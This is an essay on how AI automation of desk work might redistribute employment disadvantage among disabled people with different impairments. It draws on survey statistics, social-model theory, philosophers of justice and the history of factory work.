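# How automating cognitive work could redistribute disadvantage among people with different impairments

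## The question and where disabled people work now

Disabled people are much less likely than other people to have a job, and how much less likely depends on the impairment. Part of the difference comes from the impairment itself and part from the work employers want done. An economy where most jobs involve lifting, carrying and standing excludes different people than one where most jobs involve reading, writing and calculating. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a large and growing amount of the work of handling information, while work that takes skilled hands and a mobile body has been harder to automate. If that difference lasts, it could change which impairments keep people out of work and reduce their income.

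Two hypothetical workers illustrate the question. One is a programmer with quadriplegia, paralysis affecting all four limbs, usually from a spinal cord injury in the neck. She controls her computer by voice, works from home and earns a good salary. The other has an intellectual disability, which means he has had marked difficulty with reasoning, learning and everyday skills since childhood. He unloads and stacks boxes in a warehouse.

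Suppose that AI does most of the programming but still cannot move the boxes. The programmer may lose the only kind of well-paid work her body allows her to do, and she cannot retrain as a plumber, as a laid-off colleague could. The warehouse worker's job cannot be automated, and his difficulty with reading and arithmetic may matter less once software does both for everybody. But some of the laid-off programmers will apply to the warehouse, and an employer may well prefer them to a man who needs his instructions broken into steps. Whether he ends up better off depends on whether the software helps him more than the added competition hurts him.

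The supposition could be wrong about either physical or cognitive work. Warehouses already use robots for some tasks, and cheaper software might raise demand so much that firms hire more programmers.

### Terms

An impairment is a lasting limit in how a person's body or mind functions, such as blindness, paralysis or intellectual disability. A disadvantage is the loss of work, income or standing that an impairment leads to under a particular social arrangement. The programmer's paralysis is an impairment. If her firm closes her department and nobody else will hire her, that is a disadvantage, and it can grow or shrink while her paralysis stays the same. The social model of disability, which holds that barriers in society make people disabled, depends on this distinction. Official statistics use "disabled" more loosely, for anyone who reports difficulty with daily activities, whatever the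 cause.

Cognitive work produces information or decisions, as in writing, programming, bookkeeping or answering customers. Dexterous work, such as plumbing, nursing care and cleaning, needs skilled hands and movement in varied surroundings. The distinction has little to do with pay or prestige, and many jobs involve both kinds of work. A nurse, for example, lifts patients and keeps their charts. Stacking boxes is one of the easier kinds of dexterous work because it takes strength and mobility more than fine control.

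An AI tool helps a worker when it takes over some tasks, or makes them possible, and the employer still has reason to employ that worker. It replaces the worker when the employer can get the same output without anyone in the job. The same software can do both. A program that turns spoken instructions into code could let the programmer, who is slow at entering text, produce as much as anyone on her team. For her it would be an accommodation, which is a change to a job, workplace or schedule that lets a disabled person do the work. But it could also let the firm do the work of ten programmers with three.

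### How surveys identify disabled people

The main US employment statistics identify disabled people with six yes-or-no questions. Officials wrote them for the American Community Survey, a yearly Census Bureau survey of about 3.5 million households. In 2008 the Labor Department's Office of Disability Employment Policy, ODEP, sponsored their addition to the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of about 60,000 households that produces the unemployment rate. Until then the government had no regular measure of how many disabled people had jobs. The questions ask whether a person:

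- is deaf or has serious difficulty hearing;
- is blind or has serious difficulty seeing, even with glasses;
- has serious difficulty concentrating, remembering or making decisions because of a physical, mental or emotional condition;
- has serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs;
- has difficulty dressing or bathing;
- has difficulty doing errands alone, such as shopping or seeing a doctor, because of such a condition.

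A person counts as disabled if any answer is yes. Each yes records a functional limitation, meaning a certain type of difficulty, but not its cause. EARN's *Statistics on Disability*, a guide for US employers, points out that one member of the household usually answers for everyone in it. The answer may therefore be a parent's or spouse's judgment.

The programmer would be recorded as having difficulty walking, dressing and probably running errands. No question covers the arms or hands, so the data don't distinguish her from a 60-year-old man with bad hips who has trouble getting into the bath, although he could repair watches for a living and she could not. This gap matters because the use of the hands is much of what separates the jobs AI threatens from the jobs it does not.

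The warehouse worker would count as having difficulty concentrating, remembering or making decisions if whoever answers the question thinks his difficulty is serious. The same goes for an accountant with severe depression and a truck driver who had a brain injury last year, but the three have very different job prospects. An intellectual disability affects a person's schooling from the start, while depression may begin at forty, in someone with a degree and a long work record, and may later lift.

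Age of onset matters for physical impairments too, but the surveys do not record it. A programmer who broke her neck at thirty already had her education and professional contacts, whereas someone with the same degree of paralysis from birth had to get both while paralyzed. Many people become disabled late in their working lives. In EARN's figures, the share of Americans with a disability rises from 8.7% at ages 18 to 29 to 19.4% at ages 60 to 64.

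The yes-or-no questions also don't measure severity. A yes covers everything from a serious difficulty to a complete inability, so analysts can't adjust the threshold for counting someone as disabled. The Washington Group, an international body that designs disability questions for national surveys, instead uses graded answers, running up to "a lot of difficulty" and "cannot do at all". Counting only those top two grades, its *WG Country Disability Report United States* (2025) classifies 8.3% of American adults as disabled in 2024. Adding everyone who reports "some difficulty" enlarges the group, and CEPR's *The Disability and Economic Justice Chartbook* compares the alternative counts to show how much the total depends on the threshold.

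A July 2024 survey supplement gives some idea of how many people the six questions miss. Interviewers asked whether a health condition or difficulty limited a person's work, and which one limited it most. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People with a work-limiting health condition or difficulty by disability status* (2025) reports that 30.7 million people aged 16 to 75 had such a condition or difficulty, and 14.9 million of them did not count as disabled on the six questions. Those 14.9 million included about a third of the 2.4 million people whose main limit was a cognitive, intellectual or learning disability, and nearly half of the 13 million whose main limit was mobility. A worker like the one in the warehouse could easily be among them if he manages his errands and his family sees nothing seriously wrong with his memory.

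### Jobs, occupations and degrees in 2025

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People with a Disability* (2026) reports that 38.1% of disabled Americans aged 16 to 64 had jobs in 2025, compared with 74.8% of those without disabilities. These figures are employment-population ratios, so the people without jobs include those who are not looking for one. ODEP's figures for June 2026 are almost identical, at 38.0% and 74.8%. The ratio for disabled people of all ages is far lower, at 22.8%, mostly because of retirement, since half of them are 65 or older.

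Age explains little of the employment gap among people of working age. Disabled people are older on average, and employment falls after 55. But if they had the same mix of ages as everyone else under 65, and kept their present employment rate at each age, their employment ratio would rise only to about 41%. Most disabled people without jobs are outside the labor force rather than officially unemployed. Of the 17.4 million disabled people aged 16 to 64, 10.1 million were outside the labor force, while about 640,000 were looking for work and had none.

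Those who do have jobs are spread across occupations in roughly the same way as other workers, with a tilt toward lower-paid ones.

| Occupation, US, 2025 | Disabled workers | Other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Management, professional and related | 37.5% | 43.9% |
| – computer and mathematical | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| – healthcare practitioners and technical | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Sales and office | 21.0% | 18.6% |
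| – office and administrative support | 11.9% | 10.0% |
| Service | 20.0% | 16.5% |
| Production, transportation and material moving | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| – transportation and material moving | 8.1% | 7.2% |
| Natural resources, construction and maintenance | 7.7% | 9.0% |

The shortfall in management and professional work overstates how underrepresented disabled people are in cognitive jobs. Well over a third of it comes from doctors, nurses, technicians and other healthcare practitioners, many of whom work with their hands. Disabled workers are also more likely than others to do office support. Management, business and finance, computing, engineering, science, law and office support together are a rough measure of desk work, and they employ 35.9% of disabled workers and 38.0% of other workers. Among men, the share working in computing is 5.6% for both groups. If AI cut desk jobs across the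 board, disabled workers as a group would therefore be exposed about as much as everyone else. Their position within desk work is weaker, though, because more of them are clerks and fewer are managers.

These percentages describe only people who have jobs, and most disabled people do not. In 2023, 336,000 disabled people aged 18 to 64 worked in computer and mathematical occupations, according to EARN's analysis of the American Community Survey. That is 1.5% of all disabled people of that age, compared with 3.3% of people without disabilities. In transportation and material moving, the warehouse worker's field, it is 4.3% of disabled people and 5.9% of others.

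Before anyone applies for a job, the two populations differ most sharply in education. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 24% of disabled people aged 25 and over had a bachelor's degree or higher in 2025, compared with about 42% of others. Age explains some of this gap, because disabled people are older on average and older people are less likely to have degrees. But EARN's figures, which stop at age 64, show a similar ratio, 19% against 37%.

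British data show most clearly how much a degree matters to a disabled person's chances of having a job. *The employment of disabled people 2025* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2025) found that the employment rate was 11.5 percentage points lower for disabled graduates than for non-disabled graduates. Among people with no qualifications, the gap was 38.1 points. A disabled person whose highest qualification was the A level, the British school-leaving exam, was about as likely to have a job as a non-disabled person with no qualifications.

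A degree may protect disabled people by opening desk jobs to them, and AI may weaken that protection. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. People who finish a degree may have milder impairments than people who don't, or may have become disabled afterward, in which case some of the difference would have existed regardless of their education. Still, disabled workers in Britain have been moving into desk jobs. The share working in managerial, professional and associate professional occupations rose from 37.5% in 2013/14 to 47.5% in 2024/25.

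### Employment by type of limitation

Unlike the 2025 US release, the American Community Survey divides disabled people by impairment, though only by the six limitations. EARN's figures for 2023 show that these groups differ widely.

| Limitation, US, ages 18–64, 2023 | People | Have a job | Part-time, among those with a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 4.1 million | 59.4% | 17.5% |
| Seeing | 4.3 million | 52.3% | 21.5% |
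| Concentrating, remembering or deciding | 10.7 million | 40.8% | 32.4% |
| Walking or climbing stairs | 8.6 million | 30.9% | 26.0% |
| Doing errands alone | 7.9 million | 24.8% | 37.8% |
| Dressing or bathing | 3.3 million | 17.9% | 30.0% |
| Any of these | 22.2 million | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| None | 178.6 million | 79.6% | 17.3% |

The overall rate of 46.5% is higher than the monthly survey's 38.1%. The two surveys use nearly the same questions but cover slightly different ages and years, and their counts of disabled people differ, so the rows are best compared with one another. The rows also overlap, because 43.3% of disabled people report more than one limitation, and a person with three limitations appears in three rows. Four of the six rows fall below the average for the whole group because people with several limitations are the least likely to work, and they lower the rate in every row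 they appear in. The same pattern is directly visible in British figures, where 65.4% of disabled people with one health condition are in work, compared with 30.5% of those with five or more.

The programmer belongs in the row for difficulty dressing or bathing, where fewer than one person in five has a job, so she is already unusual in being employed. That row contains about 600,000 workers nationwide. EARN, like the British department, gives occupations only for disabled people as a whole, so the published tables do not show how many of these workers do cognitive work.

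In the table, people with cognitive limitations are ten percentage points more likely to have a job than people who have trouble walking, but British figures suggest the opposite. The British government counts people as disabled if a long-term health condition limits their day-to-day activities, and groups them by their main condition. In 2024/25, 61.1% of disabled people with a musculoskeletal condition (one affecting the limbs, back or neck) had jobs, compared with 48.4% of those with a mental health condition. The rate was 31.4% for autism and 68.8% for digestive, liver and kidney problems. About a third of people with epilepsy have jobs, according to Epilepsy Action's *New disability employment data show "little progress" for people with epilepsy*.

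In the American supplement of July 2024, the difference nearly disappears. Dividing the number of people with jobs by the total in each group gives an employment rate of about 22% for people whose main work-limiting condition was mobility, and about 23% for those whose main condition was mental health or a cognitive, intellectual or learning disability, taken as separate groups.

The three results can all be right because they cover different groups. The American question about walking counts only people with serious difficulty. In the British musculoskeletal category, 41% of people have back or neck problems as their main condition. The supplement counted only people who had already said that their condition limited their work, so it left out anyone who had successfully arranged their working life around an impairment. A deaf accountant, for example, might appear in the first US survey but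 not in the second. Severity seems to matter at least as much as the type of condition. Across conditions in the British data, the employment rate tends to be lower where a larger share of people say their condition limits them "a lot" (correlation −0.7).

Employment rates differ most within the cognitive group. Hatton (2025) reports that 4.6% of adults aged 18 to 64 with learning disabilities, the British term for intellectual disability, had jobs in England in 2024/25, compared with 75% of adults in general. Learning Disability Today's *Only 5% of people with learning disabilities in employment* reports a similar figure, 4.8%, from Charlie Mayfield's government-commissioned review of work and health. These figures almost certainly cover only adults who get support from their local council, and people with milder disabilities who manage without it would have a higher employment rate. Still,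 the equivalent American category averages 40.8%, so a rate of around 5% for one group within it shows that the question about concentrating and remembering combines people with very different employment rates.

Hatton adds that only 29% of those in work do 16 hours a week or more, which is about one in 75 of the whole group. As far as such different surveys can be compared, the warehouse worker with a steady job is therefore rarer among people with his impairment than the programmer is among people with hers. So few people with intellectual disabilities have jobs that, if automation is to help them, most of the help will have to come from employers hiring those who now have no job.

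The average disabled worker is a poor guide to either of them, and also to change over time, because the membership of the group shifts. In Britain the number of disabled people whose main condition is a mental health condition doubled between 2013/14 and 2024/25, while the number whose main condition is musculoskeletal grew by 5%. Nearly one in three people classed as disabled in one year are not classed that way the next. The official employment gap between disabled and other people narrowed for years before the pandemic. Disability News Service's *New DWP figures fail again to provide clarity on employment disadvantage* (2026) reports that researchers at Cardiff Business School traced this narrowing to a rise in the number of people describing themselves as having a limiting impairment. Once they allowed for that rise, the gap had widened slightly between 2013 and 2020. The latest headline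 rates, 53% for disabled people and 82.4% for others in April to June 2026, can be distorted in the same way.

The overall employment rate for disabled people can also stay the same while the rates for people with different impairments diverge. Suppose AI eliminated enough desk jobs to lower the employment rate of Americans who have trouble walking by five percentage points, while demand for manual workers raised the rate of Americans with cognitive limitations by four. Leaving aside people who have both impairments, about 432,000 would lose jobs and about 428,000 would gain them, so the monthly employment figure for disabled people would barely change.

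## How the organization of work turns impairments into disadvantages

If people with the same impairment can lose more work and income in one decade than in the next, the impairment cannot be the only cause of the loss. Disabled activists in Britain built a political movement on this point in the 1970s. Philosophers later stated the idea more precisely, which makes it easier to see which parts are true and what it implies when machines take over only some kinds of work.

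### The social model

The Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS), a British organization of disabled people, published a statement of aims that is reproduced online as UPIAS (2014). It called on the state to replace segregated facilities with the money, equipment and help that physically impaired people needed to move around, do productive work and live where they chose. The Union believed Britain already had the technology to bring physically impaired people into ordinary life and was failing to use it.

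In November 1975 the Union met the Disability Alliance, another campaign group. The record of their discussion, *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (UPIAS and the Disability Alliance, 1975), became a founding text of the social model. The Union argued that poverty is a symptom, not the cause, of disabled people's exclusion from work, education, housing and the rest of social life. On that view, higher benefits alone would not end the exclusion. Victor Finkelstein (1975) wrote the Union's comments for the booklet.

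The Union defined impairment as a missing or defective limb, organ or mechanism of the body, and disability as the restriction that society adds by taking little or no account of people with impairments. Disability in this sense is close to disadvantage and differs from the functional limitations that surveys count.

*Attitudes and Disabled People* (Finkelstein, 1980) describes an imaginary village where everyone uses a wheelchair. The villagers lower the ceilings and doorways because nobody needs the height. Able-bodied people who move in keep hitting their heads, cannot use the local equipment, cannot find jobs and become poor, although their bodies have not changed.

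Finkelstein also quotes a 1971 British government survey, according to which a man who has lost a leg might face no real restriction if he has a good artificial leg, a car with hand controls, fairly inactive hobbies and a sedentary job. If the sedentary job disappears, he may be badly restricted even though his impairment hasn't changed.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013, revised 2026), most supporters of the social model accept that impairments can cause discomfort and limitation by themselves. They stress social causes because the medical view of disability, which locates the problem in the person, had left those causes out. Mike Oliver, the sociologist who named the social model, stated the model most starkly in 1996, writing that "disablement is nothing to do with the body", but few people believe this literally.

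Supporters also differ over how society excludes people. Some emphasize prejudice, as when an employer won't interview anyone in a wheelchair, while others emphasize mismatch, as when every job at a firm involves climbing ladders, whatever the employer's attitude. Automation excludes people mainly through mismatch, because the programmer with quadriplegia can lose her job to it even if nobody is prejudiced against her.

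### Finkelstein's three phases

Finkelstein's monograph includes a short history of exclusion, in three phases that follow changes in the technology of production.

In phase one, before large-scale industry, people with physical impairments lived at the bottom of society alongside low-paid workers, the unemployed and the mentally ill. They were poor, and others probably blamed them for it, but they were active members of the community, some as beggars. His evidence is an 1894 magazine report about a London society that caught about a thousand beggars a year, most of them impostors. He reasons that able-bodied people could pass as "cripples", the word of the time, because cripples were a familiar part of street life.

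Phase two began with factories whose production lines were "geared to able-bodied norms". Hospitals and asylums grew at the same time and separated impaired people from their communities. New professions developed to look after impaired people, and the public came to see them as passive victims of personal tragedy. Society created disability, in the Union's sense of the word, during this phase.

Phase three was just beginning in 1980. Finkelstein thought its most important stimulus was new electronic technology for automating the production line. The same technology let even severely impaired people operate the equipment around them and live fairly independently. He expected this phase to eliminate disability, but only after a struggle, because the attitudes of phase two would outlast the conditions that had produced them.

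Finkelstein gives little historical evidence and says he is not attempting a proper historical analysis. His example for phase one dates from 1894, when Britain had already had factories and asylums for generations, so it is weak evidence about life before them. Historians would have to determine whether factories pushed impaired people out of work.

The three-phase theory ties exclusion to the physical demands of the leading technology. Factory work required speed and strength, and electronic controls require less of both, so exclusion should fall. This reasoning covers only physical impairments, and it leaves out that a machine can lower one demand while raising another. A control panel takes little strength, but its operator may have to read, remember and concentrate. Switching from handling boxes to operating a control panel would not help the warehouse worker with an intellectual disability.

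Finkelstein did not consider that electronics might eventually do the desk work too. The programmer's career is close to what he hoped for, but AI, a later form of the technology that made her career possible, could end it.

### The dominant cooperative scheme

The philosopher Daniel Wikler made a similar point about intellectual disability in a 1979 article on paternalism toward people with mild forms of it. Arneson, in *Is Moral Theory Perplexed by New Genetic Technology?* (2002), summarizes Wikler's observation that a person's traits make them able or disabled depending on how well those traits fit the prevailing scheme of cooperation. Wikler's example is contracts. Much of modern life depends on binding agreements, and so on people who can understand what they sign. A man who cannot understand a lease is at a serious disadvantage if he has to rent from a stranger, but much less so if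 he lives in a house his family owns.

In *Choosing Who Will Be Disabled*, Buchanan (1996) drew on Wikler to distinguish a defect, which belongs to the person, from a disability, which also depends on the person's surroundings. Allen Buchanan then developed the idea with Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Wikler in *From Chance to Choice* (2000), a book about genetics and justice. They examined the dominant cooperative scheme, the main institutions of work, schooling and government, whose entry requirements decide who can take full part. When a person's abilities don't fit those requirements, a society can change the person, perhaps one day by altering genes, or it can change the scheme.

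The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an impairment puts someone at a disadvantage depends on whether that person can meet the entry requirements of the dominant scheme.
2. People create those requirements and could change them.
3. Different requirements would exclude different people.
4. Therefore a society that changes its scheme changes who is at a disadvantage, even if nobody's body or mind changes.

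Each premise is partly true, and the exceptions matter for the two workers.

### What depends on the scheme and what does not

Some effects of impairment persist under any scheme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists painful conditions such as fibromyalgia, illnesses that drain a person's energy unpredictably, and many intellectual and psychiatric impairments. Flexible hours help a woman with severe fatigue, but she still has fewer usable hours in a week than her colleagues do. So the disadvantage from an impairment depends only partly on the scheme. The conclusion still holds, because it requires only that some people's disadvantages change when the scheme does.

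Disadvantage can also come from how other people react to an impairment. Jerome Siller, a psychologist who wrote a commentary on Finkelstein's monograph, pointed out that a person with burns or scars may be able to do any job and still face aversion. Automating offices or warehouses will do little to reduce that aversion.

A second commentator, Nancy Kerr, a rehabilitation psychologist who was herself physically impaired, found a flaw in the wheelchair village. Able-bodied newcomers can sit down, so they would soon get chairs with wheels and manage very well, whereas a paralyzed person in an ordinary town cannot decide to stand. Her other example is a professor in a wheelchair who teaches on the second floor. He usually reaches the classroom as easily as his students do, but when the elevator breaks, he cannot take the stairs as they can.

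Kerr argues that an impairment reduces a person's options even while it causes no trouble, and that this loss becomes apparent when circumstances change. This explains why the programmer has more to lose from AI than a colleague who could retrain for manual work. A survey taken before the layoffs would record both as employed programmers and would not show this difference.

Someone who meets a job's requirements may still not get it, because employers choose among applicants. Wikler's observation applies to the warehouse worker's competition with laid-off programmers only if the "scheme" includes the supply of other workers as well as the entry requirements. On that reading, someone can become disadvantaged even if no requirement changes.

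Philosophers also disagree about whether some traits are useful under every scheme. *From Chance to Choice* assumes that some are, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but several philosophers of disability disagree. Intelligence is the obvious candidate, since it helps with learning almost any job. If software came to do most of the reasoning that employers pay for, intelligence would lose some of its value in the labor market, but it would still help a person manage money, recognize a fraud or argue with a landlord. People with intellectual disabilities could therefore gain at work but remain at a disadvantage elsewhere.

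### How freely people can change the requirements

Many job requirements have little to do with what the job produces. Most jobs demand regular hours, uninterrupted activity, undivided attention and sociability, and employers could relax some of these demands cheaply. Finkelstein admired a 1978 housing study whose researchers took residents' bodies as given and recorded which features of their homes restricted them. One could study a job the same way, by asking which of its demands exclude a particular person and which of those are necessary for the work.

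Other requirements are expensive to change. Wikler thought that lowering the level of understanding that contracts assume would have enormous costs. Jonathan Wolff, a philosopher who generally favors changing society over compensating individuals, agrees with him about cognitive disabilities. But the law could set a lower standard of competence for a simple purchase than for a mortgage, so that someone who cannot safely take out a loan could still buy a phone.

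A change that helps people with one impairment can also harm people with another. When cities first cut ramps into curbs for wheelchairs, Kerr recalls, blind pedestrians walked into the street without knowing it, because they had relied on the curb to find where the sidewalk ended. Builders later began to mark the ramps with textured cement. That conflict had a cheap solution, but others may not, and no scheme can suit every combination of bodies and minds equally well.

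The effects of AI depend on whether it removes jobs or lowers the requirements of the jobs that remain. Suppose that every desk job disappears and all other jobs stay as they are. The programmer can no longer meet the requirements of any job, and nobody who was shut out of jobs before can now qualify for one. A person with an intellectual disability could gain if an existing job became easier, for instance because software read the delivery notes aloud and showed where each box goes, or if new jobs appeared that he could do. The same technology could bring about all of these changes, but the loss of the programmer's job does not by itself create an opening for him.

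### The conflict of interests

A society that can change its scheme has to weigh the interests of people who would gain from the change against those of people whom the present scheme suits. As Arneson explains, *From Chance to Choice* describes two legitimate interests. People whom the scheme excludes have an interest in entering it, because participating fully gives them the standing of equals who contribute as well as receive. Everyone also has an interest in belonging to the most productive and rewarding scheme in which they can participate effectively. The book calls this the maximizing interest. A scheme simple enough for everyone to take part in might produce much less.

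Buchanan and his coauthors compare the problem of organizing work to a family that plays only card games a young child can follow, which will bore the adults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a society can play many games at once. Everybody can join in some, players can adapt others, and a few will be too hard for most people, including most people without impairments. Having fewer games to choose from matters most when it leaves a person isolated or lowers their standing. The encyclopedia adds that adaptations such as plainer instructions and flexible schedules often help other people too.

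The comparison also rests on the assumption that the more rewarding game is the harder one, which may be false with AI. A warehouse where software handles the paperwork could produce more and also be easier to work in for a man who reads poorly. The same advances in software may eliminate the programmer's job. Disabled people would then be on both sides of the conflict, and a policy that protected the programmer by slowing automation could delay tools that might help the warehouse worker.

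*From Chance to Choice* offers only a tentative way to weigh the two interests. Society might first bring as many people as possible up to a good-enough level of participation, and above that level give more weight to productivity.

### Arneson's reply

Buchanan and his coauthors claim that theorists of justice worry about dividing the benefits of cooperation fairly but overlook the prior choice of a cooperative scheme. The philosopher Richard Arneson argues that this problem is not new, because dividing benefits fairly already means comparing the schemes that might produce them. John Rawls, the most influential of these theorists, did set disability aside by assuming that everyone can contribute over a whole lifetime. He did so openly, to simplify, and later writers have dropped the assumption.

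Arneson's own solution is the priority view, which holds that a gain in well-being matters more when it is larger and when the person who receives it is worse off. A society should maximize the sum of f(w) over all its members, where w is a person's lifetime well-being and f rises with w at a decreasing rate. On this view, disabled people have a strong claim on resources whenever their impairments leave them badly off. The claim has limits, because at some point a small gain that takes many resources counts for less than a large gain for someone better off.

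Suppose a city can afford only one of two programs. A job coach would raise the warehouse worker's well-being from 25 to 36 on some scale. Retraining would raise the well-being of a laid-off accountant, who has no impairment, from 64 to 81. If we simply add up well-being, retraining does more good, by 17 points to 11. If f is the square root, the programs do equally well, because each adds 1. If f is the natural logarithm, the job coach does more good, by about 0.36 to 0.24.

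Arneson admits he does not know the right weighting and rules out only the extremes, where the worse off get almost no extra weight or infinitely much. Square roots and logarithms both lie between those extremes, so the priority view does not yet determine what the city should do. He argues persuasively that choosing a scheme needs no new kind of theory, but he has not shown that the existing theory settles the choice.

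He has a stronger argument against the proposal to bring people up to a threshold of participation first. Some people would need enormous resources to reach any threshold, while the same money could greatly help others who are barely above it. He also sees no natural place to set the threshold, because lives get better or worse by degrees.

The priority view also implies that a disabled person whose life is going well overall has a weaker claim on help than one whose life is not, and many people dislike this. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Tiny Tim, the cheerful disabled boy in *A Christmas Carol*, deserves a wheelchair however happy he is. Arneson replies that well-being means access to the things that make a life good, which a cheerful temper does not provide, but he accepts the implication. By that standard, the programmer has a fairly weak claim on public help while she earns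 a good salary, and a much stronger one if AI leaves her with no work she can do.

Arneson also doubts that a society ever makes one large decision about its dominant scheme. It makes many small ones and can offset the effects of its main institutions by adjusting others. For example, it might pay firms to employ people with severe intellectual disabilities, or change who qualifies for food stamps. But a job and a benefit check are different remedies. The check replaces income but may do little for the standing that Buchanan and his coauthors associated with taking part in the scheme.

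### Work as the measure of inclusion

The British sociologist Paul Abberley, who was himself disabled, objected to making social standing depend on work at all. In *The Limits of Classical Social Theory* (1997), he argues that even a society that made every effort to bring impaired people into work would leave some of them out. Any society values some products and not others, however hard people work to make them, and a few people will be unable to produce anything it values. If full membership of society depends on work, those people can never be full members.

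He finds the same assumption on the right and the left of social theory. Eda Topliss, a sociologist in the tradition that explains institutions by their social function, wrote in 1982 that the type of impairment that excludes people may change, but a line will always separate an able-bodied majority from a disabled minority. This is nearly a prediction that automation would redistribute disadvantage without reducing it. Topliss reasoned that a society's values follow the interests of its majority, who prize independence and competitive achievement at work. It does not follow that the minority must always be the same size or lose as much income.

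Marx held that the value of a product depends on the labor time it takes under normal conditions, with average skill and intensity. Abberley thinks this captures how capitalism turns impaired people into a separate category of workers who fall short of the norm. Similarly, AI could hurt people who keep their jobs. If most bookkeepers use AI and double their output, a bookkeeper who cannot operate the software falls to half the norm while working as well as before.

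Some Marxists expected better technology and a declining need for human labor to gradually end the exclusion of impaired people. Abberley replies that this offers those who can't work in any system at best a superior form of welfare, which would leave them as marginal as they are now. He does not oppose campaigns for jobs, but he worries that a society may absorb the impaired people it finds useful and exclude the rest more firmly. Finkelstein had seen a related danger, that groups of disabled people would try to protect their status by distancing themselves from those they regard as more disabled.

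Abberley is right that employment can't be the only measure of how people with different impairments fare. Automation is unlikely to change whether people with the most severe intellectual disabilities work, and their income, their care and how others treat them matter more. But for most disabled people today, a job is a main source of income and standing. As he argues, this link depends on a society's values and institutions. If income and respect depended less on having a job, the programmer would lose less when hers disappeared.

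### Whether a change nobody chose can be unjust

The phrase "choosing who will be disabled" describes a legislature's decisions better than a market's outcomes. Programming became a good living for people who are paralyzed without anyone deciding that it should, and AI could end that the same way, through thousands of firms buying software to save money. Arneson allows for this when he writes that societies may include or exclude people "by inattention". Buchanan describes a similar fear about genetics, that many private purchases of genetic services could add up to a morally bad result without any government planning it.

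A disadvantage that society causes is not necessarily unjust. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a city spends most of its arts budget on a concert hall instead of a museum. This disadvantages deaf residents, but whether it wrongs them depends on the cost of the alternative and what other art they can enjoy. Similarly, a firm that replaces its programmers with software has not necessarily wronged the one with quadriplegia, even though she loses more than her colleagues do.

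But a disadvantage can raise a claim of justice even if society did not cause it. A state that could help hurricane victims and does not may treat them unjustly, even though no one chose the hurricane. If that is right, the programmer's claim to help depends on how badly off she becomes and how much others would have to give up to help her, not on whether a market is more like a policy or the weather.

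Philosophers disagree about whether a disadvantage can be unjust when nobody is able to remedy it. Some think it cannot, because justice can demand only what people are able to do. Others think it can, even if no one is acting unjustly. Suppose a firm buys a communications system that its blind employees cannot use, because no accessible system exists. On the first view the employees suffer bad luck, and on the second they suffer an injustice that nobody has committed. The disagreement matters less in practice than it may seem, because what is possible depends partly on earlier decisions. Developers who never tried to make an accessible version may have acted unjustly, and so may an employer who refuses to pay for a cheap upgrade.

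A rich society can support or retrain many of the people who lose work to AI, but it is harder to say who owes them this help. A firm that kept its programmers out of concern for one of them might lose business to rivals that let theirs go, so it is difficult to blame any single firm for following the market. A government, however, can change the rules for all firms at once. If it foresees that people with certain impairments will lose the only work open to them, and does nothing although it can afford to help, it has chosen to allow their exclusion.

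## What factories and computers did to people with different impairments

Finkelstein thought factories had pushed impaired people out of work and electronics would bring them back. Historians and economists have since tested parts of both claims and found them only partly true. Factories and computers made some impairments matter more and others less, but what happened to people with a given impairment also depended on their schooling, employers' hiring rules and how many other people wanted the same jobs.

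### How factories could exclude people

Before factories, many Europeans made goods at home. In Flanders, now part of Belgium, almost half the population spun or wove linen in the late eighteenth century, usually while also working a small farm. A woman who could walk only a few steps could spin at her own pace, rest when she was in pain and leave the carrying to her sister. Even if she didn't produce much, she added to the household's income, and she didn't need an employer to hire her.

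Turner (2023), in *Redefining Family Relationships*, summarizes the usual account, in which machines, strict timekeeping and standardization made the workplace hostile to people with unusual bodies. A powered machine sets the pace, so someone who works at 70% of the normal speed falls behind and may hold up everyone who depends on her, instead of simply producing 70% of the normal output. Fixed hours shut out people whose pain or fatigue varies from day to day. An owner with a hundred identical machines wants to be able to put any worker at any of them. A job outside the home also adds a journey and takes the worker away from the relatives who used to help.

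Most of these demands are physical. A fixed pace is also hard on someone who learns slowly, but a job that repeats one movement all day may be easier to learn than a craft. If only the machinery mattered, factories should have hurt people with physical impairments more than people with mild intellectual impairments.

The historian Sarah Rose's *No Right to Be Idle* attributes the growing exclusion of disabled workers in the United States not only to mechanization but also to employers' changing ideas of a good worker and the design of workmen's compensation. Her essay *Work* explains that employers who admired the efficiency movement wanted "intact, interchangeable bodies". Many countries passed compensation laws between the 1880s and the 1910s, which led employers to see disabled applicants as liabilities. A firm that hired a man with one eye might have to pay for total blindness if he lost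 the other in an accident. By the 1930s, mine owners in Botswana were using medical examinations to turn away men with clubfeet, nearsightedness, deafness or epilepsy. Textile mills had been running for more than a century by then, so their machinery cannot explain why the screening came so late.

Henry Ford's factories are the best evidence that assembly lines could employ people with severe impairments. Between the 1910s and the 1940s, Rose writes, Ford hired tens of thousands of elderly and disabled workers at full wages, after analyzing which jobs suited which bodies. According to a catalog entry from The Henry Ford museum, *Blind and Visually Impaired Workers at the Ford Rouge Plant, 1934*, blind workers could sort gauges or assemble valve bushings by touch. The entry gives an estimate of up to 13,000 disabled employees in 1927, but not how severe their impairments were. Splitting the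 work into small operations created jobs that each needed only a few abilities. Workers who lacked other abilities could do these jobs if employers matched them carefully, but few employers did so.

Demand for labor mattered too. During the Second World War, hundreds of thousands of disabled Britons and Americans found full-time jobs because employers were short of workers, although the machines were much the same as before.

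### Impaired workers in mines, mills and workshops

Turner and Blackie (2022), who had already written a history of impairment in British coal mining, conclude in *Disability and political activism in industrialising Britain, c. 1830–1850* that people with impairments kept working in significant numbers throughout the period. They call the belief that factories forced disabled people out of work "empirically dubious". Later readers missed some of these workers because "disabled" in the 1830s usually meant unable to do paid work, so almost nobody with a job was described that way. Contemporaries called a mill worker with bent legs a "cripple", and many such workers stayed at their machines for years.

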